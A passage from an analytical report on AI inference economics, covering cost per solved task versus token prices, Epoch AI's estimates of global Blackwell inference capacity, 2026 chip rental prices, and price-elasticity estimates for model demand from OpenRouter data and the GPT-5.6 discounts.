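Costs rose by 49% to 92%, less than the 100% increase in list prices. Summerville attributes the difference to shorter outputs on long prompts, but that cannot fully explain it. For prompts of 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, the typical output became longer, so the cost should have at least doubled, yet it rose by only 69%. Customers may have used more cached text or sent different kinds of requests. The two periods compared were also short, and only the second included a weekend.

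The study also measures something closer to price per token than cost per solved task, because it has no data on whether the answers were right. If an attempt involves the same amount of text with either model, GPT-5.5's success rate would have to be 49% to 92% higher than GPT-5.4's, in relative terms, to keep the model's cost per solution unchanged. A customer who already got correct answers from GPT-5.4 more than 67% of the time could not break even on the model's bill alone, because even a perfect success rate would be less than 49% higher. The upgrade could still pay for itself by reducing failures that are expensive to find or repair.

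Costs can also rise when list prices stay the same. Anthropic kept its prices unchanged for Claude Opus 4.7 but introduced a new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* (Summerville) found that it produced 32% to 45% more tokens for comparable text. On prompts above 2,000 tokens, users' costs rose by less than that, 12% to 27%, because many of the extra tokens were cached and so cost 90% less. On shorter prompts, costs fell slightly because the new model's answers were much shorter.

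### Is inference a lasting cost?

A customer who gets better results from longer reasoning pays for the extra tokens on every use. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) estimates that, in one comparison of Anthropic models, most of the improvement came from reasoning up to 30 times as long, which also made each use up to 30 times as expensive. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) points out that a developer cannot spread these costs over more uses. If progress depends on ever longer reasoning, the best models could remain expensive to use.

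Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of a given level of performance falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. Developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones, newer models reach answers in fewer tokens, and chips deliver more computation per dollar. If a task cost $50,000 when an AI system could first complete it, a tenfold annual fall would bring the cost to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. A fivefold fall would bring it to $10,000 and then $2,000.

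Epoch AI's main example uses the FrontierMath benchmark. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to answer 27% of the questions correctly. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. GPT-5.2 had a higher price per token, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months, equivalent to about fivefold in a year. This is the reverse of the earlier example, in which the model with cheaper tokens cost more per result.

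The reply has limits, some of which Epoch AI acknowledges. Small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do especially well on benchmarks and can be less reliable elsewhere, so real work may not become cheaper as quickly as benchmark tasks. There may also be a minimum size for a capable general agent, and costs could fall more slowly as developers approach it.

#### Cheaper results and more expensive records

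*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured both trends. It combined archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens models used on three benchmarks to calculate the cost of running each benchmark, including any extra reasoning. It then estimated how fast the cost of achieving a given score fell, using the models that offered the best score for their price.

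The cost fell about 5.3-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond, the set of difficult science questions, and 11.7-fold on a practice version of the AIME. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-engineering tasks, the estimated fall was 4.7-fold, but this is based on only 13 data points and is so uncertain that the cost may not have fallen at all. Across all models, including those that were poor value, the GPQA-Diamond figure was 3.8-fold. The estimates broadly support Epoch AI's range for customers willing to switch models when they find a better deal.

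Over the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both trends are possible because the record keeps improving. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of inference becoming ten times cheaper while a small improvement in the record takes 100 times as much inference. Reaching the new record then costs ten times what the old one originally did, even though the old score is now much cheaper to reach.

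In effect, Ord and Epoch AI are describing different customers. Suppose the best available result costs $100 today. A year later, a customer satisfied with that result might pay $10 to $20 for it, while one who insists on the new best result might pay $300 to $1,800. The first customer faces a high price only temporarily, while the second keeps paying more for increasingly better results.

A high initial cost can also delay adoption without preventing it. If a system first does a job for $50,000 and a person would do it for $5,000, the system's cost must fall tenfold before it can compete. That would take one year at Epoch AI's faster rate and about 17 months at the slower one. A company deciding whether to automate the job may accept that delay, but the operator of a data centre that opens in the meantime would have to find other customers.

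### Larger tasks and more spending on the same task

A rising cost per task can also mean that models are doing larger tasks, as Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, argues in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026). Larger tasks take people longer and cost more, and the same is true for AI agents. He therefore proposes measuring an agent's cost as a fraction of what a person would cost for the same task.

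Suppose a programmer charges $120 an hour and an agent completes a one-hour task for $6, or 5% of the programmer's fee. A later agent completes an eight-hour task for $48. That is eight times as much, but the programmer would charge $960, so the agent still costs 5% of the fee. Developers could lengthen the tasks agents complete many times at this ratio without making agents uncompetitive.

Suppose the later agent succeeds at a difficult one-hour task by spending $60. That is half the programmer's fee, so if spending more than doubles, the person is cheaper. Greenblatt reserves the term "inference scaling" for gains like this, which come from spending a larger fraction of the human cost.

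He expects an agent's costs to grow roughly in line with task length at first, then much faster near the limit of its ability. He suggests that an agent might need eight times as much compute for tasks twice as long in fields where answers are easy to check. Since the human cost only doubles, an agent that starts at 5% of the human cost would reach 20% after one doubling in length, 80% after two, and more than three times the human cost after three.

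Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 came from models handling larger tasks at a similar fraction of human cost. He makes an exception for some results, such as gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where much greater spending probably helped. His charts illustrate the idea with invented data, so they are not evidence for his view of 2025.

Ord makes a similar comparison with real data in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Ord used a METR chart of how time horizons grow with spending, divided each model's cost by its time horizon to get an hourly rate, and compared that rate with about $120 an hour for a human software engineer.

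The agents' lowest hourly costs ranged from 40 cents, for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, to $40, for OpenAI's o3. They cost much more on tasks near the limits of their ability. GPT-5's hourly cost rose from about $13 on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3's reached $350 on 90-minute tasks. Models with longer time horizons tended to cost more per hour, which Ord regards as moderate evidence that costs are growing faster than task length.

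These dollar figures are less certain than they look. Ord notes that METR appears to have estimated the prices of the OpenAI models from those of o1, an expensive older model, so the true costs of these models, which account for much of the upward trend, could be several times lower. His method may also overstate the cost of a typical task. A spending limit that lets an agent finish its longest tasks is far more than it needs for most shorter ones, so dividing the whole limit by the time horizon gives too high a rate. On the other hand, half the attempts at tasks as long as the time horizon fail, and a customer has to pay for those too.

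Ord and Greenblatt agree that comparing growth in cost per task with growth in task length would settle the question. If agents complete tasks three times as long each year and the cost per task also triples, their cost relative to people stays the same. If costs grow faster, the most advanced agents become less competitive even as they become more capable. The chart shows that the same agent can be good value on a short task and poor value on a long one, but it does not establish whether costs are growing faster than task length.

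### What buyers and data-centre planners need to know

A buyer should compare the cost per solved task, including the cost of checking, with the value of the solution and the price of alternatives, such as hiring a person, using a cheaper model or waiting a year. The token price matters to the buyer only through its effect on the cost per solved task.

A data-centre planner needs to know how much computing work each solved task takes and how quickly customers expect it. The example of the halved token price shows that the work per task can rise much more than the price per task. Suppose a data centre can generate a million tokens a second with either model. With the old model it solves 50 tasks a second and earns $10 a second. With the new one it solves 20 and earns $5. Customers pay 25% more per solution, but the data centre earns half as much from the same capacity and needs 2.5 times the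 capacity to solve the same number of tasks. Ord describes a similar effect for developers, who can serve fewer copies of a model at once if better performance requires more inference compute.

With GPT-5.5, customers whose prompts exceeded 10,000 tokens paid 49% to 85% more per million tokens of text, but their typical output became 19% to 34% shorter. A planner who inferred heavier use from the higher bills would have overestimated how many tokens the chips had to generate. The work per token may also have changed, since a more expensive model may be a larger one.

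Falling prices can mislead a planner who uses them to estimate computing needs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data and model design, reduce the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year. The rest of the fall in price comes from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, neither of which reduces computation. A customer's cost may therefore fall tenfold in a year while the data centre's computation for the same result falls only threefold.

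Suppose a provider uses 80 units of compute for routine tasks and 20 for customers who always want the best results, and the number of tasks stays the same. A year later, the routine tasks need only about 27 units. Total compute falls to about 87 units if the best results now take three times as much compute (60 units), but rises to about 127 if they take five times as much (100 units). The provider's need for new chips therefore depends mostly on how much compute the best results take, even though they accounted for only a fifth of the original workload.

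## How much inference the world's data centres can supply

The third premise of the case for building data centres is that the world has too few chips to generate all the tokens customers want. Epoch AI examined this in May 2026 by calculating how many tokens Nvidia's newest chips could generate if they all ran one large model, then comparing the result with several rough measures of demand.

### What one rack can do

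The calculation starts with a GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked Nvidia Blackwell chips. The rack can perform up to 720 quadrillion low-precision operations a second and read 576 terabytes a second from memory. It runs Kimi K2.6, which uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. Each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and the rack serves a batch of B users at once.

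For each stage of a request, Epoch AI calculated how long the arithmetic takes and how long moving the data takes, and assumed that the stage lasts as long as the slower of the two.

Reading an 8,000-token prompt, the stage called prefill, takes about 512 trillion operations, at two operations per token for every parameter in use. That is 0.7 milliseconds of the rack's time. Attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, brings the total to about 1 millisecond per user. Loading the parameters takes 0.9 milliseconds but happens only once per batch, so arithmetic limits the speed of prefill.

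In decode, loading the 500 gigabytes of parameters once for each of the 1,000 output tokens takes 868 milliseconds in total, regardless of how many users share the batch. Reading each user's cache adds about 0.5 milliseconds per user. The arithmetic also takes about 0.5 milliseconds per user, which is less than the total time spent reading from memory, so memory bandwidth limits decoding speed.

Because one stage mostly uses arithmetic and the other mostly uses memory, a provider can overlap them, reading new prompts while it writes answers to earlier ones. Each batch needs 1.5B milliseconds of arithmetic and 869 + 0.5B milliseconds of data movement, and these can happen at the same time:

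time per batch = the larger of 1.5B and 869 + 0.5B milliseconds

A batch produces 1,000 × B output tokens. Dividing by the time gives the rack's throughput.

| Users at once | Time per batch (seconds) | Output tokens per second, whole rack | Output tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 869 | 1.30 | 667,000 | 767 |
| 2,000 | 3.00 | 667,000 | 333 |

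Going from one user to 869 raises the rack's output about 580-fold and slows each user by only a third. Beyond about 870 users, the rack has no spare arithmetic capacity, so adding more slows everyone down without raising total output.

Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in measurements that the industry group MLCommons published in November 2026 for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of hardware. With five requests at once, the system generated 804 tokens a second, or 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests, it generated about 48,900, but each user got only 32, and one in ten waited more than nine seconds for the first token. These totals aren't comparable with Epoch AI's because the hardware and the test differ.

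The formula also overestimates output, because real chips rarely reach their rated speeds and lose time communicating with each other. Epoch AI corrected for this using 111 test runs from a collection kept by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The runs used Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same basic design. The formula matched the runs best when it assumed that racks achieved 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per step. This reduced the estimate for one rack, including the benefit of draft models, from over 600,000 output tokens a second to 400,000. The corrected figure is still an extrapolation, because the best-performing test runs used much less hardware than a full rack.

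### From one rack to the world

By the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 of the faster GB300 version, or 3.4 million chips. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens these chips could generate in total at three prompt lengths, with 1,000 output tokens per request. Multiplying each estimate by the ratio of input to output tokens gives the number of input tokens the chips would also have to process.

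| Prompt length (tokens) | Output tokens per second | Input tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 160 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 150 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 64 billion |

A prompt 16 times as long cuts output by a factor of 40. Much of the fall occurs because the chips have 16 times as much to read for each answer, and most of the rest because the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the prompt's length. At 25,000 tokens, a rack runs out of spare arithmetic capacity at about 130 users instead of 870.

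The estimate for long prompts is probably too low for coding agents, which send much of the same text again at every step. Epoch AI treated each request as a single exchange, so the chips had to process the whole prompt from scratch. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, say that long, multi-step agent work now dominates inference traffic. In the benchmark they built to represent this work, the system can reuse cached results for more than 95% of the input. At 95%, the chips would have to process only about 6,400 tokens of a 128,000-token prompt. The chips would still have to store the full cache and read it for every new token, so long prompts would still use a lot of memory and bandwidth.

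An output of 1,000 tokens is also short for a reasoning model. Processing prompts takes two-thirds of the arithmetic in the 8,000-token example, but almost none when a model generates 9,000 tokens in response to a short question. A rack might generate more output tokens per second on such work, though it would finish far fewer requests.

### Was there enough capacity?

Google, probably the largest producer of tokens, said it was processing 1.2 billion a second across all its products. That figure very likely includes input tokens. If Google processed eight input tokens for every output token, it was generating about 130 million output tokens a second, less than 1% of Epoch AI's estimate for prompts of that length.

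Epoch AI cites an estimate from the research group Exponential View that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens a second. Epoch AI concluded that Blackwell chips could generate this many output tokens with short or medium prompts, but not with the longest ones. However, if the 5 billion also includes input tokens, the chips had far more spare capacity than this suggests. With 128 input tokens for each output token, only about 40 million of the 5 billion would be output, less than a tenth of what the chips could generate at that prompt length.

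Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens programmers might use if they matched the heaviest users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converted to about a million output tokens per employee per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough for 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and in a 2025 survey 47% of developers said they used AI daily. If that share of engineers used tokens at Meta's rate or spent Apple's limit, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second in total.

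Epoch AI judged that the chips would struggle to meet this demand with 128,000-token prompts. But it calculated the demand by assuming 25 input tokens for each output token. At that ratio, the chips could generate 6 billion output tokens a second, more than even the highest estimate of demand. With 128 input tokens for each output token, Meta's total would include only about 180,000 output tokens per employee per day. The highest estimate also assumes that every engineer reached Apple's spending limit.

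On the supply side, some of Epoch AI's assumptions make capacity look larger than it is:

- Every chip serves customers, although OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025.
- Every chip is busy all day. If traffic at the busiest hour is twice the average, a provider that wants to serve everyone can use only half its capacity on average.
- Everyone uses Kimi K2.6. The price of GPT-5.5 is 7.5 times as high per output token, and Epoch AI guesses that about half of that price is profit margin, while Kimi sells at close to cost. On those guesses, a GPT-5.5 token costs nearly four times as much to serve.

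In the other direction, the calculation leaves out all other chips. Blackwell racks made up only about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

By a rough calculation, capacity in late 2025 was anywhere from ample to barely enough, depending on these assumptions. The estimate for 25,000-token prompts is 6 billion output tokens a second. Halving it for research and again for the daily peak, then dividing by 3.75 for a larger model, leaves 400 million. Adding the other 60% of the world's computing power, if it worked equally well, raises this to 1 billion. The engineers in Epoch AI's example would need about 800 million a second if each spent Apple's full $300 on Claude Opus.

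### Is demand growing faster than supply?

The stronger argument for a coming shortage is that demand is growing roughly tenfold a year, while supply, for a model of fixed size, is growing 3.4-fold. Epoch AI based the tenfold figure on the number of tokens Google processed and Exponential View's total for all providers.

If both rates continued, the ratio of demand to supply would grow about 2.9-fold each year. Even if capacity started at ten times demand, the surplus would last just over two years. If demand grew fivefold a year instead, the surplus would last about six years. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether demand grows tenfold a year.

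Growth in total tokens may overstate growth in demand for chips, because the totals include tokens from small models that need little compute. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents with the most capable models, or billions with cheaper ones. If the growth in tokens came mostly from small models, demand for chips grew much more slowly than the token count.

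Most of the tokens are probably input, and much of what agents send is cached text that takes little computation to process. Many prices were also falling as use grew, so tenfold growth in use does not mean that customers would buy ten times as much at a fixed price.

Tokens served are also an imperfect measure of demand, because providers must have had enough capacity to serve them. If usage grew tenfold while capacity for a fixed model grew only 3.4-fold, providers must have used more of their existing chips, moved customers to smaller models or served models more efficiently. According to Epoch AI, smaller, more efficient models have arguably made the growth possible. If this continues, a shortage would mainly affect people who want the largest models, while others could get today's level of performance from cheaper ones.

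But usage figures leave out requests that customers would have made if they had faced no limits. Even after accounting for these weaknesses, Epoch AI thought demand was probably growing faster than supply.

### Why newer estimates of supply growth differ

By November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Capacity to run agents had grown faster. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that it grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while total computing power grew 2.6-fold.

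The 2.5-fold figure describes growth in new sales, but inference capacity depends on all the chips in use, which can grow at a different rate. Suppose the industry sells one unit of computing power in the first year and six in the second, and sales then grow 2.5-fold a year, to 15 and 37.5. The total in use goes from 1 to 7, 22 and 59.5, growing sevenfold, then 3.1-fold, then 2.7-fold. After a boom, the total keeps growing faster than sales for a while, but the two growth rates gradually converge.

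The real figures follow a similar pattern. Sales grew about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the world's total computing power tripled while new installations grew 2.7-fold. An estimate that includes the boom will also be higher than one that starts later. Epoch AI puts growth in the total since 2022 at about 3.3-fold a year, close to the 3.4-fold in its May model. Growth in sales may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI says this slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

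The figure for agents is higher because it takes account of memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic, and newer chips have improved more in those two areas than in arithmetic speed. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the index used for this figure. The world had 2.6 times as much computing power as a year earlier, and each unit could do about 1.8 times as much agent work.

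In May, Epoch AI had found that total memory bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year and arithmetic capacity 3.4-fold, and had expected arithmetic to limit the growth of inference in the long run. Its model assumed that chips reprocess every prompt in full. Agents that reuse cached text need less arithmetic and so gain more from better memory, which may explain part of the difference between the two estimates.

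Even if supply grew 4.6-fold a year, demand growing tenfold a year would use up a surplus that started at ten times demand in about three years instead of two.

### Signs of shortage

Some providers have been limiting use, which suggests they could not serve all the demand at their prices. Anthropic, for example, cut its customers' quotas during peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times. This is evidence of a shortage at the busiest hours, but the same chips may have had spare capacity at night.

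In September, Uko (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* that OpenAI and Anthropic were also seeking facilities of 20 to 30 megawatts while they waited for much larger projects. One gigawatt would require 33 to 50 such sites, and OpenAI already had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The search suggests that both companies expected to need more chips before the large projects were ready, since a company that only wanted cheap long-term capacity would have little reason to collect such small sites.

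Construction is slow partly because power and cooling equipment takes 18 to 24 months to arrive, according to Anton McGonnell of the chip company SambaNova, who was interviewed for *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites* (Anthony, 2026). McGonnell also blames limited access to capital and new legal obstacles. SambaNova sells air-cooled racks for older buildings, so it benefits if customers believe new buildings will be late. But the small-site deals fit his account. McGonnell says newer racks need 120 to 250 kilowatts each, so a 25-megawatt site could hold 100 to 200 of them if all the power went to the racks.

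Rental prices also rose in the autumn. Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, gives figures from two price indexes for early December. The market-data firm Ornn put the rent for an Nvidia B200, a Blackwell chip, at $8.92 an hour, up 40% from $6.38 three months earlier. SemiAnalysis recorded a smaller rise of 20%, from $5.52 to $6.62, which leaves its latest price more than $2 below Ornn's.

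Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices fell while rents rose, and attributes the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Cheap tokens are poor evidence that chips are plentiful, because a provider can cut prices by serving models more efficiently or by accepting a lower profit.

### Signs of slack

By late November, some AI start-ups had rented more servers than they wanted and were quietly trying to pass the excess on to others, according to brokers cited in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*.

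The largest known example involves Anthropic, which decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips from SpaceX. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX offered them to new tenants at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate of $6.53. SpaceX also cut the rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12. This brought small customers' rent roughly into line with what large customers such as Anthropic and Google already pay, but it is still higher than either index's price for a B200.

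Rents in Ornn's index had also fallen from their peaks, by 24% since mid-October for the B300, a newer Blackwell chip, and by about 9% since early November for the B200. Together with the figures for early December, this means that B200 rents rose steeply in early autumn and then fell by a small part of that increase.

New American rules may explain some of the decline. They stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres, so owners need other tenants. The head of one cloud company told TechCrunch that perhaps one gigawatt of capacity would return to the market, too little, in his view, to cause a severe glut. For comparison, the chips counted worldwide in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* would draw more than 10 gigawatts. Ornn's head of markets described the effect on rents as a one-off dip.

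Some computing capacity can go unused during a shortage because chips differ and firms cannot always exchange them easily. A start-up's spare servers may be too few, too old or too scattered for a developer that needs thousands of linked chips to run its largest model. Anthropic's decision about the H200s may reflect their age more than the company's total needs, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that its compute spending is growing fourfold a year. In early December, rents for Blackwell chips were still 20% to 40% higher than in the summer, whereas they would probably have been lower if surplus chips were widespread. On this evidence, up-to-date capacity was still scarce, but less so than a month earlier.

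Supply will increase further in 2027. Parekh cites a JPMorgan forecast that AI chip shipments will rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, and each newer chip can do more work. According to CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), chip supply may exceed what data centres can install, and some firms that track token use already see slower growth. If new data centres open late, chips could sit unused while customers still face limits. If they open on time and growth in token use keeps slowing, chip rents should fall.

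## How demand responds when AI gets cheaper

If new data centres push down the price of AI, customers will buy more of it. The case for building relies partly on this extra demand being large enough to fill the new capacity. The price elasticity of demand measures how strongly customers respond, as the percentage rise in the quantity bought for each 1% fall in price.

Optimists often cite the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. Fortune (2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, sees "Jevons paradox in action" in AI. Token prices have fallen by more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models doubled between late 2025 and June 2026. But spending can also grow because models improve or more companies learn to use them, so these figures don't show how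 much of the growth came from lower prices.

### When efficiency raises compute use

A Jevons effect occurs when using a resource more efficiently raises the total amount used. Suppose a new method halves the compute needed per task, and competition halves the price too. If the elasticity is 1.2, purchases rise by a factor of 2^1.2, or about 2.3. Each task needs half as much compute, so total compute use rises by 15%. If the elasticity is 0.8, purchases rise only 1.74-fold and total compute use falls by 13%.

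In general, if price and compute per task both fall by a factor g, and the elasticity is ε, total compute use changes by a factor of

g^ε ÷ g = g^(ε − 1).

When efficiency gains make AI cheaper, compute use and total spending change by the same factor, and both rise only if the price elasticity of demand exceeds one. Growth in tokens or tasks is therefore not enough to show a Jevons effect, because almost any product sells more when it gets cheaper.

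The threshold changes if price and compute per task fall by different amounts. The table shows what would happen if the price of a task fell tenfold while its compute fell only threefold, as can happen within a year.

| Elasticity | Tasks bought | Total compute use | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 1.05 times | 0.32 times |
| 0.8 | 6.3 times | 2.1 times | 0.63 times |
| 1.0 | 10 times | 3.3 times | unchanged |
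| 1.2 | 15.8 times | 5.3 times | 1.6 times |

With an elasticity of 0.8, data centres would have twice as much work to do, but customers would pay 37% less for it in total. New data centres can therefore be fully used and still earn less than their owners hoped. If providers keep most of the savings, compute use can instead fall while customers spend more. For example, if compute per task halves but the price falls by only 20%, total compute use rises only if the elasticity is above 3.1.

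### Estimates from OpenRouter

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, tried to separate the effect of price on demand from other influences. They used prices and token counts from OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, and records of companies' use of Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The Azure records helped them study which models firms choose, but they estimated elasticities from OpenRouter data alone. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, many at start-ups, and programming accounts for nearly half of recent use. OpenRouter handled a little over 100 trillion tokens in 2025, about as many as Azure's AI service processed in a single quarter.

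Better models tend to be more expensive and more popular, so a simple comparison across models makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are. The researchers avoided this problem by studying open-weight models, which several providers often sell at different prices. For each provider, model and day, they compared the number of tokens sold with the price of input tokens, controlling for speed, the delay before the first token and the maximum prompt length.

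The estimated elasticity was 0.55 before adjusting for differences in quality between models. Comparing providers of the same model raised it to 1.08. The preferred estimate, 1.11, also adjusts for lasting differences between providers and daily changes in each model's popularity. Its margin of error runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, so the true elasticity could be above or below one.

Even an elasticity of 1.11 for one provider would not imply a Jevons effect across the market. Suppose two providers each sell 100 million tokens a day of the same model. One cuts its price by 10% and sells 111 million, but 8 million of the extra tokens go to customers who left its rival. Total sales rise by only 1.5%, while the average price falls by about 5.5%. The market's elasticity is therefore about 0.3, even though the provider's is about 1.1.

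Demirer and colleagues therefore doubt there is a short-run Jevons effect. They also point out that OpenRouter's software can choose a provider for the customer, partly by price, so some of the measured response may come from the software. But they don't rule out a larger effect over several years, because firms need time to decide how to use AI.

In 2026 the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published a revised version of *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, with the new subtitle *How Firms Buy and Sell AI*. It uses only the OpenRouter data, and its abstract no longer mentions elasticity or the Jevons paradox. According to passages quoted by the newsletter writer asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, many customers used the savings from falling prices in 2025 to move to better models, so the average price they paid per token stayed fairly stable.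 An elasticity for a fixed model does not capture this switching, which can raise compute use if the better model is larger or reasons for longer.

Lisk (2026) reached a lower estimate by a different method in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student paper at New York University. Individual models' prices hardly changed during the 27 weeks he studied, so he grouped each company's models into flagship, balanced and value products, whose average prices varied more. He used the number and quality of competing models to predict prices, which reduced the risk of mistaking changes in demand for responses to price.

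His main estimate is 0.78, where he assumes that customers buy as many tokens outside OpenRouter as on it. If they buy half as many outside, the estimate rises to 1.10. If they buy twice as many, the model stops giving meaningful results. Like the provider estimates, his figures include customers who switch to competing products, so the elasticity for the whole market would be lower.

An elasticity below one would also mean a company could increase its revenue by raising its price. Lisk suggests that AI companies may be keeping prices low to attract customers who will later find it hard to leave, although his data cannot test this.

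### The GPT-5.6 discounts

A much larger price change came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI discounted two of its three new GPT-5.6 models. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes what happened on its platform. From 27 July to 14 August, customers could buy Terra, the mid-range model, and Luna, the cheapest, at half price through OpenRouter. On 30 July OpenAI cut its own list prices by 20% for Terra and 80% for Luna, which brought the total reductions to 60% and 90%. The price of Sol, the most powerful model, did not change during this period.

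For large price changes, the elasticity is the logarithm of the factor by which quantity rises divided by the logarithm of the factor by which price falls. Luna customers bought 13.8 times as many tokens at a tenth of the price, so the elasticity of demand for Luna was log 13.8 ÷ log 10, or about 1.14.

| Model | Price reduction | Daily tokens | Implied elasticity | Implied spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
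| Luna | 90% | 13.8 times | 1.14 | 1.4 times |
| Terra | 60% | 5.6 times | 1.88 | 2.2 times |
| Sol | none | 1.11 times | – | 1.1 times |

These calculations are approximate. The full reductions did not apply for the first three days, and the models had been available for less than three weeks before the offer, so their use might have grown anyway. Use of Sol, which launched on the same day as Luna and Terra but was not discounted, rose by 11%. If Luna and Terra would have grown by the same amount without the offer, their elasticities fall to about 1.09 and 1.77.

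The results are a poor guide to the whole market because they include customers who switched from other models. Terra and Luna's combined share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, while competitors lost 5.3 percentage points and other OpenAI models lost 1.9. OpenRouter concludes that roughly three-quarters of the gain came from other companies. A token that a customer would otherwise have bought from Google or Anthropic counts towards Luna's elasticity but adds nothing to total demand.

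Market shares alone cannot show how many tokens moved in this way. Even if every additional Terra and Luna token had been new demand, the larger total would have reduced competitors' share by about 6.6 points. The change in total use is more informative. OpenAI's volume nearly doubled while its share rose from 7.1% to 12.4%, which implies that OpenRouter's total grew by less than 15%. Growth in paid use of the platform averaged about 9% a week over most of 2026, according to figures in EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026), so the total might have grown as much without the discounts. Some of the new use may also have come from customers who normally bought directly from OpenAI.

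When the half-price offer ended, the prices of Terra and Luna doubled, but over the next six days their combined use averaged 1.38 times its level during the offer. The increase probably came from a few large customers who were still moving work to the new models, not from the higher prices. Only about 32% of the 100,000 or more customers who had tried either model during the offer kept using them, so the accounts that stayed must have been much larger than average.

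Unlike an efficiency gain, a temporary discount lowers the price without changing the compute needed per token, so every additional token adds to the data centre's work, whatever the elasticity. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* attributes the list-price cuts to greater efficiency. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also points to pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. If Luna's compute per token had fallen by the same 80% as its list price, processing 13.8 times as many tokens would have taken only about 2.8 times as much compute.

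### Spending levels off

Between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November 2026, OpenRouter's average price per token fell by 83%. Paid use rose 44-fold and spending 7.6-fold, as EconoTimes reports. These figures give an elasticity of about 2.1, which would be a strong Jevons effect if lower prices had caused all the growth. But the models also improved, and OpenRouter may have gained customers from other sellers. The average price also falls when customers switch to cheaper models, even if no provider cuts its prices.

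Demand became less responsive to price during the year. OpenRouter's measure of elasticity fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. In the most recent four-week comparison, token use grew by 39% while spending hardly changed.

Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, describes this as elasticity falling "ever closer to zero", but when tokens increase and spending stays the same, elasticity is about one. At zero, customers would have bought no more tokens and spending would have fallen with the price. The recent figures do support his broader point that AI companies can no longer assume that price cuts pay for themselves. He acknowledges that OpenRouter is only part of the market, but says a slowdown there is notable because its users are unusually eager to try the newest models.

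### New uses take longer to appear

All these measurements cover days, weeks or months. Over several years, lower prices can also make new uses worthwhile, and these may appear suddenly when the price falls below a threshold.

Suppose a company has 1,000 contracts that are worth $1 each to check and 100,000 invoices that are worth 10 cents each. If AI costs 50 cents per document, the company checks only the contracts and spends $500. At 20 cents, it still checks only the contracts and spends $200. Someone who measured demand between these two prices would conclude that its elasticity was zero. But at 5 cents the invoices are worth checking too, and the company spends $5,050 on 101,000 documents.

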